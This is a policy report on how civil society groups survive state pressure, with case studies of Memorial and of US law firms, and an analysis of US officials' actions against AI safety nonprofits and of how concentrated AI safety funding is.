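Memorial began in the late 1980s as a movement to document Soviet political terror. It later ran two main organisations in Moscow. International Memorial kept the historical archive, and the Memorial Human Rights Centre recorded current abuses. The Justice Ministry put the centre on its foreign-agent register in 2014 and International Memorial in 2016. Both paid fines for failing to label their publications and kept working.

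In November 2021 Russian prosecutors asked the courts to close International Memorial and the Memorial Human Rights Centre. They relied mainly on missing "foreign agent" labels, and also accused the centre of justifying terrorism and extremism. One prosecutor made an argument unrelated to the labels, telling the Supreme Court that Memorial was creating a false image of the Soviet Union as a terrorist state. The court ordered International Memorial to close on 28 December, and a Moscow court ordered the centre to close the next day. The European Court of Human Rights asked Russia to suspend the closures while it considered the *Ecodefence* case, in which both organisations were applicants. Russian judges rejected the last appeals in early 2022, two months before the European Court ruled in the groups' favour.

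Memorial had obeyed most of the law, hired good lawyers and attracted worldwide support, but this did not prevent its closure. In October 2022, on the day Memorial was named a joint winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a Moscow court ordered the seizure of its offices.

Memorial's people have kept much of the work going. Former staff set up a new human rights centre without registering it, and supporters abroad formed an international association. Because Memorial had long been a network with branches in several countries, no single court could dissolve all of it. The members who stayed in Russia took the greatest risk. In February 2024 a court sentenced Oleg Orlov, a leader of the human rights centre, to two and a half years in prison for criticising the army. He left the country that August in a prisoner exchange.

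### Fighting or settling in the United States

American law firms offer a rare comparison because the same government threatened similar firms within a few weeks, and they responded in opposite ways. Law firms are businesses with paying clients, so the comparison applies only partly to nonprofits.

In March and April 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against five law firms, citing their clients, past employees and diversity policies. The orders required agencies to suspend the lawyers' security clearances, keep them out of federal buildings and review the contracts of companies that hired the firms. The contract reviews were the most dangerous measure, because they gave clients a reason to leave. Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, told a court that some clients had begun to leave within days.

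Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued. Perkins Coie got a temporary restraining order six days after Trump signed the executive order against it, and the others also won quick relief. By the end of June, four judges, two of them appointed by George W. Bush, had struck down all four executive orders as unconstitutional. The government appealed.

Paul Weiss settled by promising $40 million of free legal work for causes that both sides supported, and Trump withdrew his order against the firm within a week of issuing it. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that the order "could easily have destroyed our firm". Karp thought winning in court would not have helped enough, because clients would still have seen the firm as an enemy of the administration. Eight more firms that had not received orders also made deals, which brought the total of promised legal work to $940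 million.

Settling looked cheap for Paul Weiss, which earned roughly $2.6 billion a year and agreed to $40 million over a presidential term, less than half a percent of its income for that period. But the terms were vague, and Trump soon suggested that the firms that had settled could help with trade negotiations and coal leases. Several of Paul Weiss's best-known litigators left to start their own firm. Microsoft moved some work from Simpson Thacher, which had settled, to Jenner & Block, which had not.

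None of the nine firms that settled or the four that sued has closed because of the orders, so neither suing nor settling was necessary for survival. The firms that settled already tended to earn more from mergers and other deals, where clients often need a regulator's approval, while Susman Godfrey, which sued, does almost nothing but litigation. The firms that sued may therefore have had less to lose from a hostile government.

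The law firms' settlements also hurt nonprofits. Reuters reported in July 2025 that civil rights groups were finding it harder to get free legal help from large firms for cases against the administration. A nonprofit that makes concessions can weaken its allies in the same way, and the loss would not appear in its own accounts.

### Why survivors are a poor guide

Researchers can interview the director of a group that moved to Berlin, but a small group that gave up its lease and stopped answering emails is much harder to find. This creates survivorship bias. CEU, the Open Society Foundations, Memorial and the American law firms were all among the richest or most famous organisations of their kind. In Ethiopia, researchers could use an official register to count the groups that disappeared, but they could not tell from it whether those groups had stopped work or continued informally.

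Wealth causes a second problem, because it helps an organisation both survive and afford an expensive response. *Programmatic Flexibility and Private Funding*, a study of how international NGOs cope with restrictions, notes that larger, wealthier groups can work in a restrictive country from outside. Greenpeace, for example, runs temporary activities in China while keeping its headquarters abroad.

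An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a government attacks 20 rich groups and 80 poor ones. Four in five of the rich groups survive, compared with one in five of the poor ones, and moving abroad doesn't change either rate. Fifteen of the rich groups move, but only 5 of the poor ones can afford to.

| | Survived after moving | Survived after staying |
|---|---|---|
| Rich groups | 12 of 15 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
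| Poor groups | 1 of 5 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| All groups | 13 of 20 (65%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |

In this example, moving makes no difference to a group's chances, but anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that it almost triples them. The real cases can mislead in the same way. CEU moved successfully with the support of a billionaire founder, so its survival is weak evidence of how a group with three months' reserves would fare.

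The courts these organisations faced differed even more than their budgets did. Perkins Coie, CEU and Memorial all had good legal arguments, but Perkins Coie got relief in six days, CEU got a favourable ruling after three and a half years, and Memorial lost at home and won abroad after it had closed. The speed and independence of the judges explain these outcomes better than the quality of the lawyers. An American nonprofit should therefore be wary of basing its legal strategy on Russian cases. It should also be wary of drawing confidence from the law firms' cases if its own concerns a grant or a congressional subpoena, because American courts offer less protection in those areas.

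Whether a campaign counts as a success can also depend on when it is judged. In Kenya and Kyrgyzstan, local groups and foreign organisations campaigned together against bills to restrict NGOs. *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression* treats both campaigns as successes. Kenya's parliament rejected a 15% cap on foreign funding after campaigners warned that it would devastate a sector of 8,500 organisations. Kyrgyz legislators voted down a Russian-style bill in 2016, and some of them said openly that the country needed the foreign money. But in April 2024 Kyrgyzstan's president signed a similar law. The Soros foundation in Kyrgyzstan announced its closure the same month, after three decades of work there.

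## What officials have said and done about AI safety groups

As of early December 2026, no government was publicly known to have audited, subpoenaed or charged an AI safety nonprofit, or revoked its legal status. American officials have criticised these groups and asked one another to investigate some of the people around them. Until September 2026, most of the hostility was aimed at groups funded by Neville Roy Singham and at opponents of the data centres where AI companies train and run their models. That month, President Trump also began to attack people who warn about AI's dangers.

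The table separates statements from requests, in which one official asks another to act. A request is more serious because it goes to an agency with legal powers, but it leads to an inquiry only if the agency opens a case.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Type | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Senator Cruz | Asked four agencies about AI staff on outside salaries | Inquiry into the agencies | Outside funders |
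| November 2024 | Senator Cruz | Asked the Justice Department to investigate a British nonprofit | Request | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits | Private litigation | Critics of OpenAI |
| June 2026 | House Energy and Commerce Republicans | Asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing | Request | Foreign campaigns against data centres |
| June 2026 | Senator Cotton | Asked the Justice Department for a full investigation | Request | Singham network |
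| July 2026 | Rep. Gooden and five others | Asked the Justice Department to look for breaches of disclosure law | Request | Singham network, and advocates on AI infrastructure or export controls |
| By September 2026 | David Sacks | Denounced a "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Statement | Groups linked to effective altruism |
| September 2026 | President Trump | Called AI's critics traitors and revolutionaries | Statement | AI safety advocates and data-centre opponents |
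| September 2026 | Defense Department | Posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Statement | Effective altruism |
| 16 September 2026 | Justice Department | Reminded the public of the penalties for unregistered foreign agents | Statement | Nobody named |
| 23 September 2026 | Reps. Smith and Moolenaar | Urged the IRS to investigate | Request | Tax-exempt groups allegedly serving China |

### Senator Cruz's letters

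In July 2024 Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation, the FTC and the Transportation Department about their AI staff. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets outside organisations pay the salaries of some federal officials. The White House had said it completed more than 100 actions under President Biden's AI order, and Cruz argued that agencies must have borrowed staff to do so, according to Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff*.

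His question was reasonable. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found advantages in the programme but warned that the government's personnel office did not know how often agencies used it. The funder Axios singled out was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, not an AI safety group. But AI safety funders have also paid for staff in Washington. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding fellows through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to work on AI in congressional offices and agencies.

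That November Cruz asked Merrick Garland, then attorney general, to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British AI safety research nonprofit, should have registered under FARA. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* lists his reasons. GovAI's staff had lobbied in Washington, commented on federal AI policies and spoken at a Senate forum. The group was also co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz dismissed GovAI's American branch as a shell with a "virtual office".

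Cruz had an arguable case under FARA's broad definitions, since GovAI is British and its employees lobbied for it in Washington. He had much less evidence for his larger claim that European governments were using such groups to impose their rules on American companies. The conference shows that GovAI worked with the British government, but not that the government set its aims. GovAI has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, which is American. Some of the contacts Cruz complained about began when American officials asked for public comments or invited speakers to the forum.

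Cruz became chairman of the committee in January 2025, which gave him much more power to demand records. No subpoena from him to an AI safety group has become public, nor has any Justice Department action against GovAI.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

The best-known compulsory demands for information from AI safety groups came from OpenAI. In 2025 the company was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. Lawyers for either side in a civil case can subpoena outsiders who may have evidence, and government officials don't choose the targets. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of the groups opposing its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a tiny group that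 monitors AI companies.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home as he sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his communications about Musk and about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode had campaigned for. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief in the case on Musk's side and that it was fair to ask who was funding it. Encode said it was not funded by Musk.

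Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money. OpenAI had in effect asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring. He also said his group had been unable to get insurance because of OpenAI's subpoena.

OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, who gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, but its questions about a state bill had much less to do with his lawsuit. Whatever OpenAI's motive, its questions were not government retaliation, and the groups could not have sued it under the First Amendment, which restrains officials rather than companies. But an official demand would probably do similar damage, because an insurer nervous about a company's lawyers would be at least as nervous about the Justice Department's.

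### The letters about data centres

In June 2026 Republicans in Congress began to treat opposition to data centres as a problem of foreign influence. Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and other senior Republicans on the committee wrote to FBI director Kash Patel and the White House to request a briefing on foreign campaigns to block American data centres. Days later Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes both letters.

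Cotton asked for a full investigation of a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party" that he said was manipulating American opinion on data centres. His main example was Singham. He accused Singham's nonprofits of producing material against American AI infrastructure for years, with the Chinese government as "ultimate paymaster". He complained that nobody in the network had been charged under FARA. *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* (Nomani, 2026) reported the request on 10 June. Later that month, news broke that a Manhattan grand jury was investigating Singham's funding.

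On 21 July, Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House Republicans sent Blanche a broader request (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They too named Singham, along with the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small far-left party. They named no AI safety group, but they asked the department to examine whether any organisation that lobbies or campaigns on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA and, more generally, whether nonprofits were hiding foreign influence on technology policy.

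The request's mention of export controls could expose AI safety groups to investigation, because several of them lobby Congress on that subject. They generally want tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China, while Beijing wants looser ones, so they are unlikely to be lobbying on its behalf. An investigator following the request's wording could still start by asking them who their donors are.

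On 23 September Jason Smith and John Moolenaar urged the IRS to investigate China-linked money behind opposition to data centres, according to Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*. Smith's committee had subpoenaed the Singham groups, and Moolenaar chairs the House committee on competition with China. The ban on ordering audits does not apply to members of Congress, so they were free to make the request.

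Most opponents of data centres have little to do with AI safety. They are often residents who worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and they would object even to a data centre that ran only safe models. AI safety groups mainly worry about what the models can do, wherever the computers are. The two causes overlap a little, since activists who want to pause AI development have reason to welcome anything that slows data centre construction. But a group that writes technical standards for testing AI models gains nothing when a county refuses a building permit.

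### The evidence of foreign influence

Gooden and his colleagues relied largely on two reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a pro-bitcoin think tank, and one by OpenAI. Both organisations have some stake in the subject, since OpenAI needs data centres and many bitcoin miners now make money by hosting AI companies' computers. Their findings may still be correct, but Congress should want confirmation from a source with less to gain.

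The institute's first report, from May 2026, supports three claims in Gooden's letter. The first is that Chinese and Russian state media attack American data centres and export controls while their own governments invest heavily in AI. This coverage is good evidence of what Beijing and Moscow want Americans to think, but it does not connect either government to an American group. A Utah farmer worried about the water supply and a Chinese official who wants the United States to fall behind can oppose the same data centre independently.

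The second claim, that nonprofit networks with foreign-linked funding have opposed American AI infrastructure, rests mainly on the Singham groups. Singham's ties to Chinese media operations make it reasonable to suspect that his gifts came from the Chinese government or that it directed them, but prosecutors have not publicly shown either. In its second report, in June, the institute accused the Party for Socialism and Liberation of leading a nationwide campaign against the American AI supply chain. It called the party "the political arm of the Singham network".

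The third claim is that "significant foreign-connected funding" reaches groups involved in debates about AI infrastructure, energy and data centres. The letter gives no amount and names no donor. Its description could cover money from a European foundation as well as money from Beijing. A climate group with a European grant might oppose a gas-powered data centre because it opposes burning gas for power.

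OpenAI published its report, *PRC-Linked Influence Operations Are Targeting AI Debates in the US*, on 10 June 2026, the day Fox News reported Cotton's request. Such operations usually work through fake accounts and personas, and a company may be well placed to catch those that use its tools. But proof that an operation targeted a debate doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind, let alone that real organisations took part. Gooden and his colleagues were careful to say only that recent reporting "raises questions" about how far foreign-linked groups were shaping the debate.

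In one prominent version of the accusation, Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who wants to build a data centre in Utah, suggested that China was paying his opponents. *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (Hampton, 2026) reports that he later conceded he had "no evidence", and that two of the groups he had named sued him and Fox for defamation. The article also cites a Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans, including 63% of Republicans, opposed a data centre in their area. A foreign campaign might add to opposition on that scale, but it's very unlikely to have created it, and even the headline about China "throwing gasoline on the fire" implies that the opposition already existed.

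AI safety groups have foreign connections, which are mostly open. GovAI is British. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the Russian-born Canadian who co-founded the Ethereum network. Other groups have organised the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Western and Chinese scientists sign joint statements about the technology's dangers. Signing a statement together does not give the Chinese scientists control over the others, and nobody has produced evidence that the Chinese government funds or directs an AI safety nonprofit. A hostile committee could still make these meetings sound sinister.

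### Trump's posts and the attack on effective altruism

In September 2026 several industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, and some prominent figures called for slower development. Trump rejected the idea of an international slowdown. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that on 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

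The same day, Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He warned "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. In another post he applied the phrase "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" to people who say that AI will destroy the world or that data centres are bad for their neighbourhood. A few days later he wrote that the government would be looking for "BAD" actors and could use "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" to do so.

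These posts went further than the letters from Congress. Cotton had accused a network of taking Chinese money, while Trump accused people of serving a bad cause because of what they said about AI. Much of the AI safety field says similar things. Trump did not name an organisation or a crime.

Trump administration officials made effective altruism their main target. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, apparently referring to Anthropic's refusal of the department's contract terms. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a coordinated effort that cast effective altruists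 as the enemy. In October, *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics* (Kyrylenko, 2026), published in the right-wing magazine the New American, objected that the president's ambitions for AI do not override constitutional rights.

Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, sees the attacks as an attempt to discredit public worry about AI before it leads to legislation. Effective altruists are an easy target because they are mostly young, white, male and highly educated, and 70% of them lean left, according to a 2024 survey of the movement. The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public so far. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

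Evidence of a retaliatory motive is usually hard to find, but if the IRS or the Justice Department moved against an AI safety group now, the group's lawyers could start with the president's own posts, which were meant to frighten such groups. The lawyers would still have to connect the posts to whoever opened the case.

### The Justice Department's notice

On 16 September, two days after Trump's first posts, the Justice Department issued a press release about unregistered foreign agents. It warned "both citizens and noncitizens" that they must register or face up to five years in prison if they act as agents of a foreign power in public activities, such as demonstrations, designed to further that power's propaganda or other goals. The department added that it protects the First Amendment rights of people who express their opinions publicly. The release named nobody and did not mention AI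 or data centres, as Hampton acknowledged.

Klippenstein, an independent journalist, concluded that the real targets were critics of AI. He pointed to the timing, Trump's talk of treason and Cotton's complaint in June that nobody had faced charges. His guess is plausible, but he overstated the notice's scope when he wrote that anyone who furthers a foreign power's "goals" in public must notify the government. The department's wording covers only people who do so as that power's agent. Marching against a data centre does not make someone China's agent, even if the march pleases China, but a marcher who skims the notice could easily think it does.

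By contrast, Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) treated the notice as a threat to demonstrators against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. The two readings are compatible if officials had the Singham network in mind. Its groups campaign on both data centres and wars, and prosecutors were already investigating it, but the notice does not show whether officials meant that network.

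Lawyers mostly read the notice as a sign of more enforcement in general. In *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, the law firm Wiley told clients that more cases might follow after a quiet year, and advised anyone doing political work for a foreign principal to check that they were complying. Wiley did not connect the notice with AI. David Aaron and Adam Hickey, two former Justice Department national security lawyers, discussed the announcement, which they considered "unusual," on the podcast *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (2026).

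Wiley also explained that the notice covers Section 951 of the criminal code as well as FARA. Section 951 applies only to agents of foreign governments and officials, and prosecutors usually use it against people who behave like spies. An American AI policy group funded by a British foundation therefore has little to fear from it.

Bondi's 2025 instruction to reserve criminal charges for conduct resembling espionage also makes a case against an ordinary advocacy group less likely. According to Danilewitz and colleagues, the instruction covers both laws. A foreign-agent case announced two months after the notice fits that policy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) reports that a grand jury indicted Igor D'iu over an alleged scheme to spy on a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. The charges include stalking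 and identity document fraud, and none concerns advocacy.

### The complaint about concentrated money

There is a serious argument against AI safety groups that doesn't depend on the Chinese theory. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, argues that organisations linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation and would hold American companies back. On this view, a few rich people have paid for the researchers, the advocates and some of the government staff who say AI is dangerous, so their agreement only appears independent.

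Some facts support this. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes largely from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funds a large share of the field. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported that Coefficient Giving was considering spending $1 billion on AI. If it paid for five reports from five groups in favour of a bill, a Senate aide who read them all would have heard from fewer independent voices than it seems, and the covers may not mention the shared funder.

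*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) adds a commercial motive. If regulation costs small companies more than large ones, Anthropic might gain from the rules its allies' groups support. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Scribner notes deep ties between effective altruism and Anthropic's first employees and funders, although neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group co-founded by Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation.

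Democrats have also raised concerns about undisclosed influence. In December 2023, leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee told the National Institute of Standards and Technology that its plans to fund outside research on AI safety lacked transparency.

AI safety groups and their supporters point out that Coefficient Giving publishes most of its grants in an online database, which is one reason journalists can trace them. They add that other large funders, such as Buterin, have no connection with Moskovitz, and that the groups ask for measures Anthropic would not obviously choose for itself, such as the mandatory audits in the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders. They also note that their opponents are well funded. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and executives in the industry.

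The last answer undermines the idea that AI safety money is uniquely sinister, but it is weaker than it looks, because voters may reasonably want both sides to disclose more. Critics are right that the funding is concentrated and that calling a group with one main donor "independent" can be misleading. But they have not shown that the donor dictates the groups' conclusions. The founders may have already believed that AI was dangerous, and then gone to the funder most likely to agree with them.

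Concentrated funding is legal. A charity could lose its tax exemption for serving Anthropic's private interests, but having a donor who owns shares in the company would not be enough to prove that it did.

### Whether any government has gone further

No case against an AI safety group is known in the United States, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Tax examinations and grand jury investigations are secret, and a charity under investigation may prefer not to alarm its donors. The four criminal tax investigations that the New York Times reported in November concern left-wing groups that nobody has publicly identified. But none of the targets named in the New York Post's account of the Treasury's plans, which the Senate Finance Committee published in a letter from its senators, is an AI safety group.

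Britain's closest case looks like ordinary enforcement after a financial shock, and it had nothing to do with anyone's opinions about AI. In January 2023 the Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into the Effective Ventures Foundation, which housed several effective altruism projects, including 80,000 Hours, a service that steers people towards careers in AI safety. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the movement, had just collapsed, and the Commission wanted to know whether the charity's assets were at risk. It found that the trustees had acted properly. The British government also runs its own AI Security Institute, which pays outside researchers to study AI security.

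No comparable case has come to light in the European Union. Since 2025, conservative members of the European Parliament have attacked EU grants to environmental groups, arguing that the groups used public money to lobby. AI safety groups are less exposed to this complaint because most of their money is private.

No AI safety group in India is publicly known to have lost its licence to receive foreign money, but the rules under which the Centre for Policy Research lost its licence would also apply to AI safety groups.

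China has no publicly known case of retaliation against an AI safety group either, but this is poor evidence of tolerance. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that is well known abroad, is a social enterprise rather than a campaigning charity, and it works on subjects the government has endorsed. A Chinese nonprofit that publicly opposed the state's plans for AI would struggle to find an official sponsor, a bank account or a venue, so the authorities would rarely need to close one down.

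## How AI safety funding would fare if a major funder were hit

A few donors supply most of the money for AI safety groups, so a government that wanted to weaken these groups could disable one large funder. That could cut the income of many groups at once, including some that officials had never heard of.

### Who pays for AI safety work

The most recent count of AI safety funding is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, updated 1 November). Manifund, a platform that makes small grants itself, compiled it from grant databases, job adverts and funders' statements. The estimates add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

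| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast, repeated in September |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Manifund's guess from a June statement |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target in hiring material it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The upper limit of its plan for the year |
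| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100 million | A target in an August job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Recommendations of 30 September, since revised |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Various, up to 1 November |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

The totals are rough. Some money appears twice, because Coefficient pays for other funders' grants, and Macroscopic's plan includes causes other than AI.

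On these numbers, Coefficient's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, even though its giving more than doubles. The fall depends on other funders doing what they said they would. By 1 November, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of the AI grants it described in June. If it paid out nothing in 2026 and Longview gave only as much as in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 68%.

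Coefficient's grantmaking has grown very quickly. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* puts Coefficient's total grants in this field at $330 million by 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and over $1 billion expected for 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher because it includes a second Coefficient fund for catastrophic risks.

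Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Governments pay outside researchers much less. The British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has just over £27 million, part of it from companies and charities. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency and the National Science Foundation offer university teams awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on AI safety. Neither programme could replace a large private funder, and neither is meant for groups that lobby.

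New donors have been slow to arrive. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders were all long established in the field. New donors may also not give what they announce. In December 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* mentioned Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund as one of the new donors starting to make larger grants. The fund had once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the money seemed not to have materialised and that the figure was no longer on the fund's website.

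### Weak points that funders share

Good Ventures has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. An inquiry that occupied Coefficient's staff would slow the work of finding and checking grants but leave Good Ventures' money untouched. If officials targeted Good Ventures instead, Coefficient's staff could still assess proposals but would have far less money to recommend.

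Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund. A group with grants from Coefficient and both of these funds could lose part of all three grants if something happened to Moskovitz's fortune, even though the grants come from different funders.

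Some groups depend on Coefficient more than their announcements suggest. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names several principal supporters of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. But Coefficient alone promised $28.7 million over three years, according to a Coefficient grant record copied by Longterm Wiki, so it probably supplied most of the total. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. It doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six, and each doubling of its spending would halve the time its reserves last.

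Many of the same people also have ties to several organisations. JueYan Zhang, who heads the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety grants. The person who led that Schmidt programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, was until recently a trustee of the body that appoints part of Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, who built up Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking, later joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. None of this is improper in a small field, but an investigator who obtained one person's emails could learn about several organisations, and a scandal at one could damage the others.

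Sharing a legal entity also exposes projects to that entity's problems. When Britain's Charity Commission opened its inquiry into Effective Ventures in 2023, the charity housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and the Long-Term Future Fund, so an order restricting its transactions could have stopped payments at all three. Effective Ventures later began spinning off its projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made 100 to 200 small grants a year through 2024, recorded only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy. Until a smaller successor replaced the fund, researchers who needed $30,000 had to look elsewhere. Manifund expects the successor to give about $4 million in 2026, compared with the $5 million to $6 million a year that the old fund gave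 through 2024.

Most of the money is also under American jurisdiction. Three funders on Manifund's list are based in Europe: Astralis in Britain and Sweden, Macroscopic in Switzerland, and the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin. Together they account for about 11% of the money expected in 2026. The IRS could not revoke their charitable status in their own countries, but American groups that took their grants would have to consider whether they were acting for a foreign principal.

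Finally, several funders have wealth tied to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who started the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic also took part. All of them had other wealth, so a fall in Anthropic's value would not ruin them. The OpenAI Foundation is much more exposed, because most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

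### How long one organisation could last

The effect on a single organisation depends on its runway, which is how long it can keep operating on its reserves and remaining income. Take a hypothetical group that spends $5 million a year, gets 60% of its income from one funder and holds six months' reserves, or $2.5 million. It spends about $417,000 a month. If the main funder stops paying, the others still provide about $167,000 a month, which leaves a gap of $250,000. The runway is the reserves divided by the monthly gap:

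$2,500,000 ÷ $250,000 = 10 months

The answer changes a lot if anything else goes wrong at the same time.

| After the main funder stops | Monthly gap | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | $250,000 | 10 months |
| A funder that gives 15% also stops | $312,500 | 8 months |
| Lawyers cost $100,000 a month | $350,000 | 7 months |
| All other income stops | $417,000 | 6 months |
| The group cuts its spending by 20% | $167,000 | 15 months |

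Ten months of reserves also gives a group less than ten months to find new money. Directors cannot lawfully spend all the reserves before closing, because the group will still owe notice pay and rent. If closing down costs $500,000, they have to find new money or start closing within eight months. Some of the reserves may be money that a donor gave for one project, which the group can't spend on salaries for other work. And if a government freezes the group's bank account, as India did to Amnesty, the group can't use its reserves until a court releases them.

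Replacing a funder takes time as well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. A group with enough money for ten months might therefore complete only one round of applications before it had to lay people off.

### Measuring how concentrated the money is

Counting funders makes a group look safer than it is, because a donor of 5% counts as much as a donor of 60%. Economists who study monopolies use an index that corrects for this, named after Orris Herfindahl and Albert Hirschman. It squares each share and adds the squares, so large shares dominate the result:

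H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose, again hypothetically, that a group has six funders, who provide 60, 15, 10, 5, 5 and 5% of its income. Then

H = 0.60² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.36 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0075 = 0.40

If a group has n equal funders, each provides 1/n of its funding, and the index is also 1/n. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. Here that number is 1 ÷ 0.40, or 2.5, so the group's funding is about as concentrated as if it had two or three equal donors, even though it has six.

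Applying the same calculation to the whole field with Manifund's figures gives an index of 0.54 in 2025, equivalent to 1.9 equal-sized funders, and a forecast of 0.33 in 2026, equivalent to 3.0. If the forecasts hold, funding would be meaningfully less concentrated, but still concentrated for a field in which Manifund lists 13 funders.

The index assumes that funders are independent, but in this field they often aren't. If the funders who provide 60%, 15% and 10% of the hypothetical group's funding all drew on the same fortune, that fortune would supply 85% of the total. The index would rise to 0.73, equivalent to 1.4 equal funders.

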